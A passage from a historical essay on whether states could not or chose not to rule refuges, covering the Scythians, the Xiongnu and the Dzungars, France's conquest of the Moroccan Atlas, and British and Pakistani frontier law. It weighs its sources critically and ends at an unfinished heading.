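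The Scythians kept a day's march ahead of the Persians and led them through the lands of neighbours who had refused to help the Scythians. Later they attacked Persian foraging parties, but turned back whenever they met infantry. They left some cattle for the Persians to capture, hoping to keep them in the country until they ran out of supplies. Darius eventually slipped away at night, leaving behind his weakest soldiers and the asses, whose braying made the camp sound occupied.

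According to Herodotus, the plan also helped the Persians escape. The Scythians had destroyed pasture and blocked springs, so they looked for the retreating Persians where there was still grass and water, but the Persians went back along their own tracks. The Scythians could also retreat only while they had somewhere to go. Earlier, a neighbouring people, the Agathyrsi, had lined up on their border and threatened to fight, and the Scythians had turned away.

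Mitchell (2022), in *Scythians and other Pontic peoples*, dates Herodotus's writing to about 420 BCE, ninety years after the campaign, and finds his distinctions between the steppe peoples not fully convincing. Parts of the story are hard to take literally, such as the Scythians breaking ranks before a battle to chase a hare. Herodotus admits that he could not find out how many Scythians there were. He also describes Scythians who farmed near the Dnieper and so had crops to lose. The tactics make military sense, and a Persian failure on the steppe is plausible, but the details are poor evidence of what happened.

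### Were people outside the early states better off?

In *Against the Grain* (2017), Scott extends his argument about Southeast Asia to the world's earliest states. He thinks their people had more disease, a poorer diet and harder work than most people outside. The Babylonian laws of Hammurabi punished anyone who sheltered a runaway slave. People outside could raid the grain stores, trade with the towns, or accept payment for not attacking. Scott calls the long period that ended about four hundred years ago a golden age for "barbarians", by which he means people no state ruled.

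Trade between herders and farming states suited both sides because grassland and farmland produced different things. In the HKW journal excerpt, Scott adds that states could rarely force people outside their borders to trade, so the exchange was mostly voluntary.

Scott's evidence on health comes largely from comparing hunter-gatherers with early farmers, so it doesn't show that herders in Mongolia lived better than Chinese peasants two thousand years ago. The historian Samuel Moyn also complained that Scott never seriously defends his suggestion that people outside states were more equal. Steppe graves give some support to Moyn's objection. Rogers (2007), in *The Contingencies of State Formation in Eastern Inner Asia*, cites an elaborate burial mound at Arzhan, in southern Siberia, as a sign of established social ranks in the ninth century BCE.

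Some people left China for the steppe. Lattimore, the historian whose ideas Scott borrowed for Zomia, argued that China's frontier walls served to keep Chinese farmers in as well as herders out. One defector, Zhonghang Yue, served the Xiongnu, the confederation that ruled Mongolia from the end of the third century BCE. He told envoys from China's Han dynasty to bring silk and grain of the right quality, or horsemen would trample China's crops at harvest. One adviser's defection is weak evidence of how many peasants crossed the frontier. But Barfield also reports that Chinese dynasties restricted border trade because they feared losing control of districts that became too closely tied to the steppe.

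### What the Xiongnu took from China

The anthropologist Anatoly Khazanov argued that herders depended on farming societies for the things they could not supply themselves. Barfield likewise thinks that most herders ate a good deal of grain, and they also wanted cloth and metal. Herders could fetch grain from much further away than the Chinese could cart it, because camels lived on pasture while Chinese draft oxen ate grain. A harvest near the frontier could therefore be worth a herder's journey even if it was not worth hauling to the Chinese capital. Iron was harder to buy because the Han had banned its sale to herders. In 121 BCE the government condemned 500 merchants in its capital to death for selling iron pots to a visiting delegation.

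Barfield also argues that the Xiongnu and their successors were "shadow empires", which formed in response to a united China and lived on wealth taken from it. In 201–200 BCE the first Han emperor attacked the Xiongnu, who surrounded his army and forced him to seek peace. The Han agreed to make annual payments and, as the Association for Asian Studies explains, to send a princess to marry the Xiongnu ruler, or shanyu. At their highest, the payments came to 200,000 litres of wine, 92,000 metres of silk and slightly less than 100,000 litres of grain.

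These were small amounts for a population that Barfield puts at perhaps a million, facing more than fifty million people under Han rule. The grain would have weighed about 75 tonnes, enough to feed fewer than 400 people for a year if each needed 200 kg. The silk came to about nine centimetres per person across the whole population. The payments could not have supported ordinary herders, but they could have bought the loyalty of a few hundred important men, which Barfield thinks was their purpose. Tribal leaders accepted the shanyu's authority because he could get them luxuries and trading rights that they could not get alone, and ordinary herders benefited from the border markets.

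The Xiongnu kept the goods coming by raiding deep into China, withdrawing before the army could respond, and then offering peace on better terms. They avoided occupying farmland because they would have had to defend it. Officials at the Han court argued that payments cost less than war. According to Barfield, no native Chinese dynasty sustained an aggressive policy against the steppe beyond one emperor's reign. By 840 the Tang dynasty was paying the Uighurs, who then ruled Mongolia, 500,000 rolls of silk a year.

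Barfield also claims that steppe empires rose and fell with united Chinese dynasties, but his own table of dates fits this only roughly. The first Turkish empire began in 552, 37 years before the Sui dynasty reunited China, and the Mongol empire began in 1206, when China was divided between rival dynasties.

### Di Cosmo's objection and the archaeology

The historian Nicola Di Cosmo traces the Xiongnu empire to Chinese aggression. According to Pines's review of his book *Ancient China and Its Enemies*, Di Cosmo reverses the usual account of the frontier walls, arguing that northern Chinese states built them deep inside herders' territory to hold pasture they had recently seized. In 215–214 BCE the newly united Qin empire attacked the Xiongnu in the Ordos, the grassland inside the bend of the Yellow River. Di Cosmo argues that this crisis made Xiongnu society more military and produced a warrior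 aristocracy, which then centralised power and demanded Chinese goods. If so, payments from China helped maintain the empire but did not create it.

Barfield and Di Cosmo also disagree about why the peace treaties failed. Barfield thinks the shanyu alternated raids and peace as a strategy, whereas Di Cosmo thinks he could not stop his own chieftains from raiding. The raids fit either explanation, though Barfield's would be stronger if they usually stopped when the Han paid more. But the Association for Asian Studies attributes one quiet period after 195 BCE to the Xiongnu's war against rivals in the west, which had little to do with either Han payments or the shanyu's control over his chieftains.

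Di Cosmo (1999), in *State Formation and Periodization in Inner Asian History*, agrees that steppe empires needed outside wealth and divides their history by how they obtained it. The empires relied on tribute until 551 and on trade and tribute until 907. They then developed separate administrations for herders and farmers, and from 1260 they taxed conquered populations directly.

Archaeology weakens the idea that the herders depended on China for food. Rogers describes evidence of farming in several parts of the steppe. At Ivolga, a settlement near Lake Baikal inside the Xiongnu empire, an estimated 2,500 to 3,000 farmers could have supplied grain and vegetables to much of the surrounding region. If 3,000 people grew a fifth more than they ate, they could have fed 600 others, more than the Han grain payments could feed. Steppe leaders also had sources of luxuries besides China, because people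 had traded metals and valuable goods across Central Asia since the Bronze Age.

Rogers also doubts that state formation in China and on the steppe were directly linked, because states appeared much earlier in China. This is a weaker argument against Barfield, who connects the Xiongnu to the unification of China in 221 BCE rather than to the first Chinese states.

Scholars still disagree about whether herders formed states. *Political Complexity in Nomadic Empires of Inner Asia* notes that the known steppe empires do not fully meet the usual criteria, which include a developed legal system and a specialised bureaucracy. In *Social Complexity, Inner Asia, and Pastoral Nomadism*, Kradin (2019) reviews the labels scholars have given these empires, which range from "pre-state" to a separate "nomadic civilization". The Xiongnu nonetheless had imperial governors who supervised local chiefs and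 commanded regional armies. A steppe family could escape Chinese taxes but still have to send its sons to fight for the shanyu, the Xiongnu ruler.

### How long could an army eat on the steppe?

Earlier calculations showed how far a cart could carry grain. A similar one shows how long an army could stay in grassland with no farms to plunder. Suppose that each soldier has *n* pack animals, that each animal carries *L* kilograms of food and eats *f* kilograms of it a day, and that the soldier eats *r* kilograms. The food lasts

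days = *nL* / (*r* + *nf*)

With the same figures as before (a mule carries 130 kg and eats 2.25 kg a day, and a soldier eats 1.36 kg a day), one mule per soldier carries enough food for 36 days, and two carry enough for 44. Adding more mules can never stretch the supply past 58 days, because each mule has to eat too. An army also needed food for the march home, so it had to turn back after 29 days at most, and herders only had to stay out of reach until then.

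Animals that live on grass alone remove this limit, and one per soldier would give about 96 days. However, grazing takes hours out of each day's march, and a large army, whose warhorses also need grass, soon strips the pasture around its camps.

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644, struggled to supply its armies in its wars with the Dzungars (also spelled Zunghars), a western Mongol people. In 1690 its army defeated their ruler, Galdan, but long supply lines over difficult ground let him escape, according to The China Project's *The Zunghar–Qing Wars and colonization in Central Asia*. The Qing needed more horses to carry supplies than to fight.

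With depots along its route, an army had to carry only enough food to reach the next one, so it no longer had to turn back when its first load was half gone. But someone had to fill the depots, in a dry region far from China's main farmland. Earlier governments had told frontier soldiers to grow their own food, or had given merchants a share in the state salt monopoly in return for delivering grain. Qing officials relied more on cash and private trade, as Frog in Well's *Grain supply and military logistics in 18th century China* (2005) explains in a discussion of the historian Peter Perdue's work.

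At first the markets worked badly. In Gansu, the province on the route to the northwest, a good harvest could lead to famine the next year, because farmers could not afford to store their cheap grain. The government set up granaries, and these famines eventually ended as trade grew. In *China Marches West*, Perdue also connects the conquest to world trade. Europeans paid silver for Chinese silk and porcelain, and the Qing spent some of it on frontier garrisons, campaigns and horses. The Qing bought some of the horses from peoples they later conquered.

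### The destruction of the Dzungars

The Qing rulers were Manchus who had adopted many Mongol institutions and married into Mongol families. Many Mongols preferred them to the Dzungars, so the Qing could use Mongol support against another steppe power. Galdan had begun to build a more settled state by founding towns, bringing in farmers and craftsmen, and setting up a simple administration. These gave him resources that herding could not, but also left him with things an invader could capture. Idanthyrsus had boasted that the Scythians had nothing of that kind to lose.

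The Kangxi emperor led three expeditions against Galdan in the 1690s. Galdan asked Mongol princes, Tibetans, Uyghurs and Russians for help but got little. Russia had signed the Treaty of Nerchinsk with the Qing in 1689, which settled part of their border and allowed trade. The Treaty of Kiakhta in 1727 extended the border along Mongolia and made the trade more regular. Russia now risked losing its trade with China if it backed the Dzungars. A review of Barfield's later book *Shadow Empires* in the Asian Review of Books describes the two expanding empires as catching the steppe peoples in a "pincer movement".

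Galdan died in 1697, but his successors rebuilt Dzungar power and fought the Qing for decades. In 1755 the Qianlong emperor, Kangxi's grandson, sent troops deep into the steppe. Perdue argues that earlier Qing campaigns had aimed to defeat the Dzungars, but that the final campaign aimed to annihilate them as a people. The Qing annexed their land and used settlers to help hold it. According to Perdue, this gave the Qing lasting control, which earlier Chinese dynasties had not achieved.

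Times Higher Education's *The final steppe for Qianlong* (2006) puts the Mongol dead after two years at "tens, if not hundreds, of thousands". Nobody had a reliable count of the Dzungars beforehand. Smallpox killed many of them and others fled, so even a good estimate of how far the population fell would not show how many the soldiers killed. Amursana, a Dzungar leader who had first helped the Qing and then rebelled, crossed the border into Russia in 1757 and died of smallpox in Siberia.

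## How did France end the independence of Morocco's mountain tribes?

France conquered the mountains of Morocco between 1907 and 1934 much as the Qing had conquered the steppe. Its army advanced from one supplied post to the next and recruited the neighbours of the people it was fighting. Moroccan sultans had rarely been able to tax the high Atlas. Some tribes there fought on for twenty-two years after the sultan accepted a French protectorate in 1912.

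### Land that paid and land that did not

Moroccans called the sultan's government the makhzen, literally "warehouse". The land it taxed was the bled el-makhzen, and the rest was the bled es-siba, or "land of dissidence". In *Extreme Ethnography*, an essay on French explorers, Edmund Burke III writes that around 1900 the government could barely collect taxes in the plains and that most of the countryside was outside its control.

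The sultan collected much of his revenue by arriving with an army. In 1893 Hassan I led between 15,000 and 30,000 men on a six-month march from Fez through the Tafilalt oases, on the edge of the Sahara, to Marrakesh. At the soldier's ration used earlier, they would have eaten 20 to 40 tonnes of food a day, and the districts along the route must have provided most of it. A tribe therefore had to feed the army even before it paid any tax, and it could stop paying once the army had moved on.

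Tribes that refused to pay often still accepted the sultan as a religious leader, because he claimed descent from the Prophet Muhammad. In 1818 a coalition of Berber tribes defeated Sultan Slimane's army, said to number 60,000, and captured the sultan. They treated him with reverence and let him go. They had fought to keep his soldiers out of their valleys, and apparently did not want to end the sultanate.

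### Gellner's balanced tribes

The anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who began fieldwork in the High Atlas in 1954, tried to explain how tribes there had kept order without a government. *Gellner and Geertz in Morocco* (Tobolka, 2003) reviews his model and the long debate over it.

In the model, each tribe consisted of clans, each clan of smaller groups, and so on down to families, all tracing their descent through men. When two men quarrelled, their closest relatives took sides. Brothers who opposed each other united against a cousin, and brothers and cousins united against another clan. The two sides were usually about equally strong, so both had reason to settle. Hereditary holy men, the *igurramen*, lived in villages between the tribes and arbitrated. They did not fight and belonged to none of the tribes' descent groups, so neither side had to treat them as rivals.

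Gellner also linked the model to how clans were spread across the land. Each clan had members in every zone, from the desert edge to the high pastures, so a family could move in with relatives when the rain failed. This spread also gave each clan a stretch of the tribe's frontier, and so a reason to help defend it.

Abdellah Hammoudi, a Moroccan anthropologist, objected that the tribes were less equal than Gellner claimed. Conquered groups and newcomers remained lower in status, and chiefs came from a few powerful families. Some holy men also preached to crowds, raised armies and took part in struggles for the throne, which does not fit well with Gellner's description of them as peaceful arbitrators.

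Henry Munson checked the model against accounts of actual conflicts. In David Hart's material from the Rif, the worst quarrels were between close male relatives over inherited land, and each man drew supporters from factions that cut across kinship. Hart then gave up the theory. Munson also argued that nobody had described a real conflict in the Atlas that fit the model. Gellner replied that the ordinary tribes had been "at the edge of my field of vision" while he studied the holy men. This weakens his case, because most of the population belonged to those tribes.

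Clifford Geertz rejected the model more completely and saw only small alliances that kept forming and breaking up. However, he worked around Sefrou, an Arabic-speaking town that had long been under the state, so his findings are weak evidence about the High Atlas. Wolfgang Kraus later found that the Ait Haddidou of the High Atlas did think of themselves as smaller groups within larger ones. Gellner's model therefore seems better at describing how people understood their tribe than at predicting whom they would fight beside.

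### How French scholars drew the line

In 1883 Charles de Foucauld, a former French officer disguised as a poor rabbi, set out to map the Atlas. French officers were still using his book a quarter of a century later. Between 1900 and 1907 more than two dozen French study missions followed him into the south, many of them in disguise and carrying hidden instruments. Local people were often hostile. Foucauld wrote that this was because Moroccans took any European traveller for a spy preparing an invasion, not because of religious fanaticism, and the Moroccans were largely right. But one geologist, Abel Brives, travelled in European clothes with his wife and met friendly people, some of whom asked for French protection.

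Burke (2014), in *Lessons from French Morocco*, argues that this research helped France justify its claim to Morocco. French officials told rival powers that France understood Moroccan society best and so was best qualified to govern it. They promised to respect the sultan and existing institutions. In practice, Burke says, they ignored the best of their own research and relied on simple contrasts brought from colonial Algeria.

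Moroccan historians have argued that tribes moved between paying taxes, bargaining and rebelling, and that French writers turned this relationship into a fixed border between makhzen (government) and siba (anarchy). Conquest could then look like restoring the sultan's authority over his own land. In 1930 the French wrote a similar division into law with a decree that set up separate customary courts for many Berber-speaking tribes.

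The division French scholars described had some basis. The phrase "bled es-siba" probably goes back to an eleventh-century legal commentary, and many tribes did refuse taxes. But the critics are right that the siba was part of Moroccan politics. Ahmed al-Hiba, who led resistance in the south in 1912, had himself proclaimed sultan, and so did a leader in the Tafilalt two decades later. People who rejected the rule of any sultan would probably not have supported these men.

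### Posts, roads and great chiefs

French troops landed at Casablanca in 1907, after a crowd killed European workers at the port. They took the plains fairly quickly. In September 1912 Colonel Charles Mangin's 5,000 men met about 10,000 of al-Hiba's followers at Sidi Bou Othman, north of Marrakesh. Four of Mangin's men died, and about 2,000 of al-Hiba's. Great chiefs of the south, including the El Glaoui brothers, then helped the French take the city. The brothers were among the chiefs Europeans called the "Lords of the Atlas", who had guarded the main mountain passes for the makhzen. These lords now did much the same for France, so it did not have to conquer that part of the mountains itself.

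Hubert Lyautey, who governed the protectorate from 1912 to 1925, gave priority to *Maroc utile* ("useful Morocco"), the districts with the best farmland, mines and trade routes. His troops set up posts, built roads and bridges behind them, and encouraged markets nearby. *A Constellation of Outposts* (Wadia, 2018) describes intelligence officers who acted as local administrators and built networks of patronage. A tribe deciding whether to submit could therefore expect trade and favours as well as soldiers. The roads also made supply easier, since posts that trucks or carts could reach no longer depended on constant mule trains.

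In June 1914 France sent up to 14,000 troops in three columns to take Khenifra, the main town of the Zaian, a Berber confederation in the Middle Atlas. They took the town, but the Zaian and their leader, Mouha ou Hammou, withdrew into the surrounding hills. On 13 November the garrison commander, René Laverdure, led 43 officers and 1,187 men out to attack a camp at El Herri. His force killed at least 182 people, but the Zaian attacked it on the way back and killed 33 officers and 590 men, half of the force. The French estimated their opponents at 5,000. That would have been nearly a quarter of all the Zaian, including children, so either the estimate was too high or other tribes had joined in.

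*The Battle of El Herri in Morocco*, a study based on French archives and Berber oral tradition, documents physical and sexual violence by French troops. It argues that Lyautey and his circle used the French defeat there to promote their own philosophy of conquest. Accounts of a gentle advance through markets and roads come largely from those same officers, so they warrant some caution.

Lyautey lost most of his regular troops to the First World War, but he kept his posts and slowly added more. French posts along the river at Khenifra threatened the lower pastures that Zaian flocks needed when snow covered the high ones. In 1920 some of Mouha ou Hammou's sons went over to the French. By 1933 the fighting in the Middle Atlas had killed nearly 4,400 soldiers on the French side, about half of them Moroccan irregulars (goumiers and partisans).

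### The Rif republic

Spain had its own protectorate in the north, where Abd el-Krim, a former judge, led the mountain people of the Rif in an uprising that destroyed a Spanish army around Annual in the summer of 1921. Estimates of the Spanish dead range from about 8,000 to more than 13,000. The rebels captured artillery and machine guns, and Abd el-Krim founded a republic with its own government and army. Spain responded in part with mustard gas, some of it dropped from aircraft.

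In April 1925 Abd el-Krim's forces attacked the line of French posts along the Ouergha river and came close enough to threaten Fez. France suffered about 6,000 casualties by July. *Desperate Siege*, a newspaper report from that month, describes a post that held out for five weeks while aircraft dropped ammunition, medicine and ice. By the time a relief column arrived, half of its 500 men were dead or wounded. *Desperate Siege* shows that aircraft could bypass difficult terrain, though only with small loads.

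France sent about 80,000 reinforcements in July and put Marshal Philippe Pétain, who had commanded at Verdun, in charge of the campaign. Lyautey resigned. Pétain used whole divisions along a continuous front, as in the First World War. In September Spain landed an army on the Rif coast, so Abd el-Krim had to fight on two sides. He surrendered to the French in May 1926. *Maroc 1907-1934* (De Fleurian, 2019), a history of the colonial infantry's operations, records that tribes north of Ouezzane seized French-held positions as late as March 1927.

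Abd el-Krim did more damage to European armies than any other leader in these mountains. But his success led France and Spain to combine against him, and his republic had territory, guns and a capital that they could capture. Tribes further south, which had no government to defend, held out for up to eight years longer.

### The last Atlas campaigns

At the end of 1930 France still faced a front of about 1,500 km, from the Tafilalt to the Atlantic. One of its four sectors was the El Glaoui family's zone of influence in the Draa valley. Antoine Huré, the new commander, planned to finish the war in three years by massing troops against one objective at a time.

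The fighting of the previous years showed why he wanted large forces. In June 1929 tribesmen surrounded a battalion near Ait Yacoub and inflicted heavy losses on it. They then besieged the post there, where, according to Time, 360 soldiers held off about 3,000 attackers. Seven battalions had to come to the rescue, and the French halted operations in another sector until August, losing two months of a short campaigning season.

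An American officer who watched the 1932 campaign described Huré's methods for the U.S. Naval Institute. The army worked in "mobile groups", typically six infantry battalions with artillery, cavalry and two squadrons of aircraft. Several groups closed in on an area from different sides, each strong enough to survive an attack by everyone in the area. Staff used air photographs to locate markets, water sources, fortified villages and paths. Planners considered it very important to capture water, pasture and the points that linked one confederation to another.

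At their peak the groups had about 23,000 men, more than the entire population of the resident tribes opposing them, which the French estimated at 15,000 to 20,000. Nomads, deserters and outlaws who had fled there from other parts of Morocco nearly doubled the number of fighters, to about 10,000. The refuge became more crowded as it shrank, and the residents resented the newcomers, who competed with them for scarce food and grazing.

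Between May and October the unconquered area in the central High Atlas shrank from about 15,300 square kilometres to 5,850. Yabiladi reports great loss of life when the Ait Sokhman fought the French at Tazizaout from 20 August to 10 September. The American officer depended on the French staff for his figures and admired their methods, so his account is more reliable on how the army fought than on what it did to the people it conquered.

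His account also offers a rough test of Gellner's model. French officers had learned that a column would seldom meet more than 4,000 rifles within twenty kilometres. The tribes could not supply a larger force, and their men were reluctant to leave the area around their strongholds. Friction of terrain therefore hindered the defenders too, since food was just as hard for them to move. Loyalty to kin did not produce an alliance large enough to stop converging columns, and the French pushed between confederations to keep them from helping one another. This does not refute Gellner, who was mainly explaining cohesion inside a tribe.

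### Bou Gafer and the wells

In early 1933 the last resisters in the Saghro, a range south of the High Atlas, retreated to its highest massif, Bou Gafer. foreignlegion.info's *1933 Battle of Bou Gafer* describes peaks of more than 2,000 metres that were almost impossible to approach. Most of the defenders were Ait Atta, led by a chief named Assou Oubasslam. Huré sent two mobile forces against them. An assault on 28 February failed to take the massif, and Henry de Bournazel, one of the best-known French officers in Morocco, died in it.

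The French then seem to have relied more on siege. A unit history on les-tirailleurs.fr records that Moroccan troops who reached the foot of one peak on 3 March stayed strictly on the defensive until the Ait Atta surrendered on 25 March. *Battle of Bougafer*, an unsigned account, dates the start of the battle to 13 February, forty days before the surrender, and describes a severe blockade and air raids from Ouarzazate. The air raids had not been enough to end the resistance quickly.

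Water was even more important at Mount Baddou that August. The Auckland Star's *Morocco Conflict* (1933) reported that tribesmen in caves had held up the French for five days, while pilots saw people gathering around the wells. By then 3,500 had surrendered, and the French had put them in a camp. *The Atlas Berbers*, another newspaper account of the last campaigns, says bombing had limited effect because shells could damage a cave only by going straight in through the entrance. Aircraft flew low and dropped 100 kg bombs beside the openings to bring down the roofs, but in the Kerdous valley soldiers still had to creep up with hand grenades. *The Atlas Berbers* adds that the French had driven people to heights where they could no longer reach the streams, and that 6,000 survivors surrendered.

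The final campaign, in the Anti-Atlas, ended in March 1934. At Ait Abdallah, one of the last battles, the French used 18 aircraft in three days of fighting. Abdellah Zakour, who led the defenders, is remembered for saying afterwards that there were "no more bullets, no more words".

### What closed the refuge, and why it took so long

Encirclement probably contributed more to the French conquest than any single weapon. Mountain people had survived earlier armies by moving away and returning when the soldiers ran out of food. Once the French could keep troops on several sides of a massif for weeks, the people there had to live on whatever water, grain and grazing were inside the ring. Roads and posts made this possible, and the army often built and fought in the same operation. In June 1928, for example, commanders used battalions working on a track near Taghzirt to seize the mountain beside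 it.

Aircraft sped up the method by finding wells and villages and supplying cut-off posts. Artillery could reach fortified villages that had been safe from a sultan's army. But neither could hold a mountain, and many of the soldiers who did were Moroccan. Men from newly conquered districts also knew the ground. In December 1930, tribes that had recently changed sides captured the fort of Tissouit, and the French then occupied the neighbouring massif without a fight.

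The slow pace was partly deliberate. Lyautey wanted the profitable districts first, and the French usually tried negotiation before they attacked. Lyautey also punished commanders who lost many men by taking risks. He removed Mangin after heavy losses at El Ksiba in 1913, and in 1918 he reprimanded an officer who had lost 238 men in an oasis ambush. The First World War took away his best troops, and the Rif War drew the army north just as it could have turned to the High Atlas. Snow closed the highest ground from late October until May.

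Once Huré had enough troops and orders to finish the conquest, he needed a little over three years. He inherited two decades of roads, maps, posts and alliances, as well as aircraft that could photograph a valley before his men entered it, so his speed does not show that France could have done the same in 1912. In 1914, Laverdure had gone into the hills with far fewer men, and half of them died within a day's march of their base.

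## Could states not reach the refuges, or did they choose not to?

France left the highest parts of the Atlas until last because other districts were worth more to it. For most refuges it is harder to tell whether a state was waiting for a better time to conquer them. A state takes a place when it expects the revenue and security to exceed the cost of conquering and holding it. It may leave a place alone because it cannot raise that much, or because it could but would lose by doing so. No soldiers come in either case, so the people who live there cannot tell which reason applies.

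### Two refuges and one king

We can tell whether a state was unable to take a refuge or chose not to only when something changes. Suppose a king can spare 100 pounds of silver a year for new conquests. A mining valley behind a steep gorge would bring him 200 pounds a year, but its garrison would cost 150. A poor plateau would bring him 30 pounds a year and cost 40. He holds neither, because he can't afford the valley's garrison and would lose money on the plateau.

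| What changes | Mining valley | Poor plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays free: he cannot find 150 pounds | Stays free: he would lose 10 pounds a year |
| Both places double in value | Stays free: he still cannot find 150 pounds | Falls: it brings 60 pounds and costs 40 |
| The king can spare 160 pounds | Falls: he can now pay the garrison | Stays free: he would still lose 10 pounds |
| Costs fall by half | Falls: it costs 75 pounds | Falls: it brings 30 pounds and costs 20 |

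If a state takes control of a refuge because the land has become more valuable, it could probably have done so earlier but chose not to. When a state takes control after its army gets a new road or weapon, it may have been unable to do so before, or it may have chosen not to.

Real cases are harder to classify. A king might borrow against the silver he expected from the mine to pay for a conquest. A plateau whose people raid the king's villages may be worth taking for security, even at a financial loss. The Qing seem to have judged the Dzungars' grassland this way. Rulers who have failed to conquer a place also have good reason to claim that they never wanted it.

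### Land that Rome did not want

In the early first century CE, the Greek geographer Strabo claimed in his *Geography* that the Romans could have held Britain but scorned to. He argued that the Britons were too weak to threaten them, and that collecting tribute would take at least one legion and some cavalry, whose cost would cancel out the gain. Rome already earned customs duties on trade with Britain, and Strabo expected it would have to lower them if it imposed tribute. In the second century, the historian Appian reported seeing envoys in Rome from poor peoples who wanted to become Roman subjects. The emperor turned them down because they would be of no use to him.

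On its own, Strabo's remark is weak evidence. He admired Augustus, who had not conquered Britain, and a loyal writer would naturally describe this as good sense. But he was apparently right that Rome could have taken Britain earlier. The emperor Claudius invaded in 43 CE, and Rome held most of what is now England and Wales for more than 350 years. There is little sign that crossing the Channel had become cheaper since Augustus's time. Claudius had come to power after his predecessor's murder and badly needed a victory, so Britain was worth more to him than to Augustus, whatever revenue it brought in.

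### Law for the plains, custom for the hills

The British in India wrote this kind of choice into law. The Government of India Act of 1935 allowed them to class several hill districts of Assam, including the Naga and Lushai Hills, as "excluded areas". Laws passed by the elected legislatures did not apply there unless the governor ordered it. British troops had conquered these hills decades earlier, so the state could reach them. Officials argued that the rule protected hill people from moneylenders and settlers. It also spared the government the expense of ordinary courts and police.

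Other frontiers had similar laws. *Frontier governmentality* (2023), a working paper on how empires ruled their borderlands, gives examples from northern Kenya to India's North-West Frontier, in what is now Pakistan. There, the Frontier Crimes Regulation of 1901 left most legal cases to councils of elders. A British "political agent" approved or overturned their rulings and could punish a whole community for one person's crime. The area had few police and almost no taxes or schools, and people said that British authority extended only a hundred yards on either side of the main roads.

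The viceroy, Lord Curzon, told some 3,000 tribal leaders in 1902 that his government had "no wish to seize your territory or interfere with your independence". Like Strabo, he had reason to present this restraint as a virtue. The British had spent decades trying to impose their legal system on the Pashtun clans, who resisted it strongly, and the area ran at a loss because harvests were poor and security was expensive. The British may have lacked the means to govern the area fully, or they may have decided that doing so would never pay.

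Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Choosing Ungoverned Space*. Pakistan kept the regulation after independence in 1947 and withdrew it district by district. In the mid-1960s, the Green Revolution brought new high-yielding varieties of wheat. They argue that the new seeds helped poor wheat land most, because good land already produced well, and that the cost of controlling the frontier hardly changed in those years, since neither the army nor its possible opponents had gained important new weapons. If the government had left land alone because governing it didn't pay, the regulation should have disappeared first from districts with poor wheat land.

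Researchers used legal documents to determine whether the regulation applied in each of 403 sub-districts, counting the princely states, which had their own rulers, as under it. The share of sub-districts under the regulation fell from 47 percent in 1962 to 24 percent in 1965 and 12 percent in 1978. After the new seeds arrived, the share fell by 27 percentage points more in sub-districts with below-average suitability for wheat than in the others. However, the British decision of 1901 had no clear connection with wheat once the researchers allowed for terrain, location and distance from Karachi, the main port.

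This is the closest match in the literature to the doubled values in the table, and it suggests that Pakistan could have governed much of this land earlier. But the timing fits poorly, because the largest withdrawal came in 1965, the year the new seeds first reached the Punjab, and the wheat harvest grew mainly between 1966 and 1969. Officials must have acted on what they expected the land to produce, or for some other reason. The share had also fallen to 34 percent by 1964, before the seeds arrived. The result held within Balochistan alone, so Pakistan's 1965 war with India is unlikely to explain it. When the researchers added suitability for gram (chickpeas), the estimate for wheat stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. They also found no tax records detailed enough to show that the land yielded more tax afterwards. The published version, *Extending the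 formal state* (2024), still concludes that Pakistan withdrew the regulation first from the areas that gained most.

They report no widespread violence as the state moved in. People on the frontier may have wanted roads, courts and the new seeds. If so, the same change that made their land worth taxing also made them less likely to resist, and even in a case this well documented, it is hard to tell whether the state moved in because the land was worth more or because its people were easier to rule.

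The last tribal areas, along the Afghan border, kept the regulation until 2018. When the government ended it there, it exempted the areas from several taxes for five years, so it can't have been seeking quick revenue. International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, described the state's authority in these areas as "tenuous by design" and held that the arrangement benefited the army and the civil bureaucracy. The areas were also a poor refuge, since residents escaped most taxes but could lose their homes or freedom for something a cousin had done.

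### Rulers who wanted quiet more than taxes

A ruler may also leave people alone because governing them would cause trouble. Slater and Kim (2015) make this argument in *Standoffish States*, in direct reply to Scott, who described the urge to count and standardise people as built into the modern state. They think rulers put preventing political challenges first and collecting revenue second. Their "standoffish" state deliberately avoids learning about much of its population in detail or administering it routinely. It may rule through local strongmen, set groups against one another, send in the army or drive people out.

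Researchers looked at countries with armed uprisings, where a government has the strongest reason to find out who lives where. In British Malaya, thousands of Chinese had fled the cities during the Japanese occupation and settled without permission at the edge of the jungle. The government knew they were there but did little about them. One historian blamed "tidakapathy", a pun on the Malay for "never mind". When a communist uprising spread through these settlements in 1948, the British at first used only force. From 1950 they moved the squatters into guarded "New Villages", which at first were little more than prison camps. They expanded ordinary administration on a large scale only after insurgents killed Henry Gurney, the highest British official in the country.

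Governing the squatters was no cheaper by then, and the war had probably made it more expensive. But leaving them ungoverned had become more dangerous, and the British found the money. This is good evidence that the earlier neglect had been a choice.

The Philippine case is less clear. When peasants rebelled after the Second World War, the government gave machine guns to local police forces and relied on landlords' private guards. Ramon Magsaysay, who became defence minister in 1950, disbanded many of the guards and brought the armed forces under one command. Once the rebellion was under control, the landlords took back most of their power. Slater and Kim treat the Philippines as a state that preferred not to govern its villages directly. But provincial politicians, many of them landlords, largely controlled that state, so a president who wanted to govern the villages directly might not have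 been able to.

In Burma, the army expelled its Karen units in 1948 and later tried to cut rebels off from food, money, information and recruits by emptying whole districts. Slater and Kim conclude that these campaigns had almost nothing to do with making people legible to the state. But the Karen villagers' testimony from the 1990s suggests otherwise, because it describes soldiers registering the people they had moved. Slater and Kim also say the government could not collect revenue effectively, so its apparent lack of interest in legibility may partly reflect a shortage of administrative staff.

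All three cases date from after 1945, when rulers no longer had to fight wars to get workers for their rice fields. Slater and Kim themselves contrast the modern Burmese army, which drives people out, with the old kings, who wanted as many subjects as they could get. Their argument is therefore much stronger for twentieth-century governments than for the kingdoms that Scott wrote about.

An older example comes from southwest China. For centuries the court had recognised hereditary native chiefs there and left most local government to them. From 1726 the official Ortai, with the Yongzheng emperor's support, replaced many of them with appointed magistrates, often by force. Chinese settlers and miners were moving in, so the land was worth more, and disputes with the chiefs were becoming more frequent. A large revolt followed in Guizhou in 1735. After crushing it, the next emperor exempted the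 Miao of the newly conquered districts from land tax and let them settle their own disputes by custom. He kept paying for garrisons there, although the land would bring in very little revenue.

But the Qing left most of the chiefs beyond the Mekong in place. Their territory was further from the Chinese lowlands, and malaria killed many of the soldiers sent there. The Qing may therefore have left some chiefs alone for generations because they were not worth the trouble, and others because removing them would have been too difficult.

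### Slave raiders and steep ground

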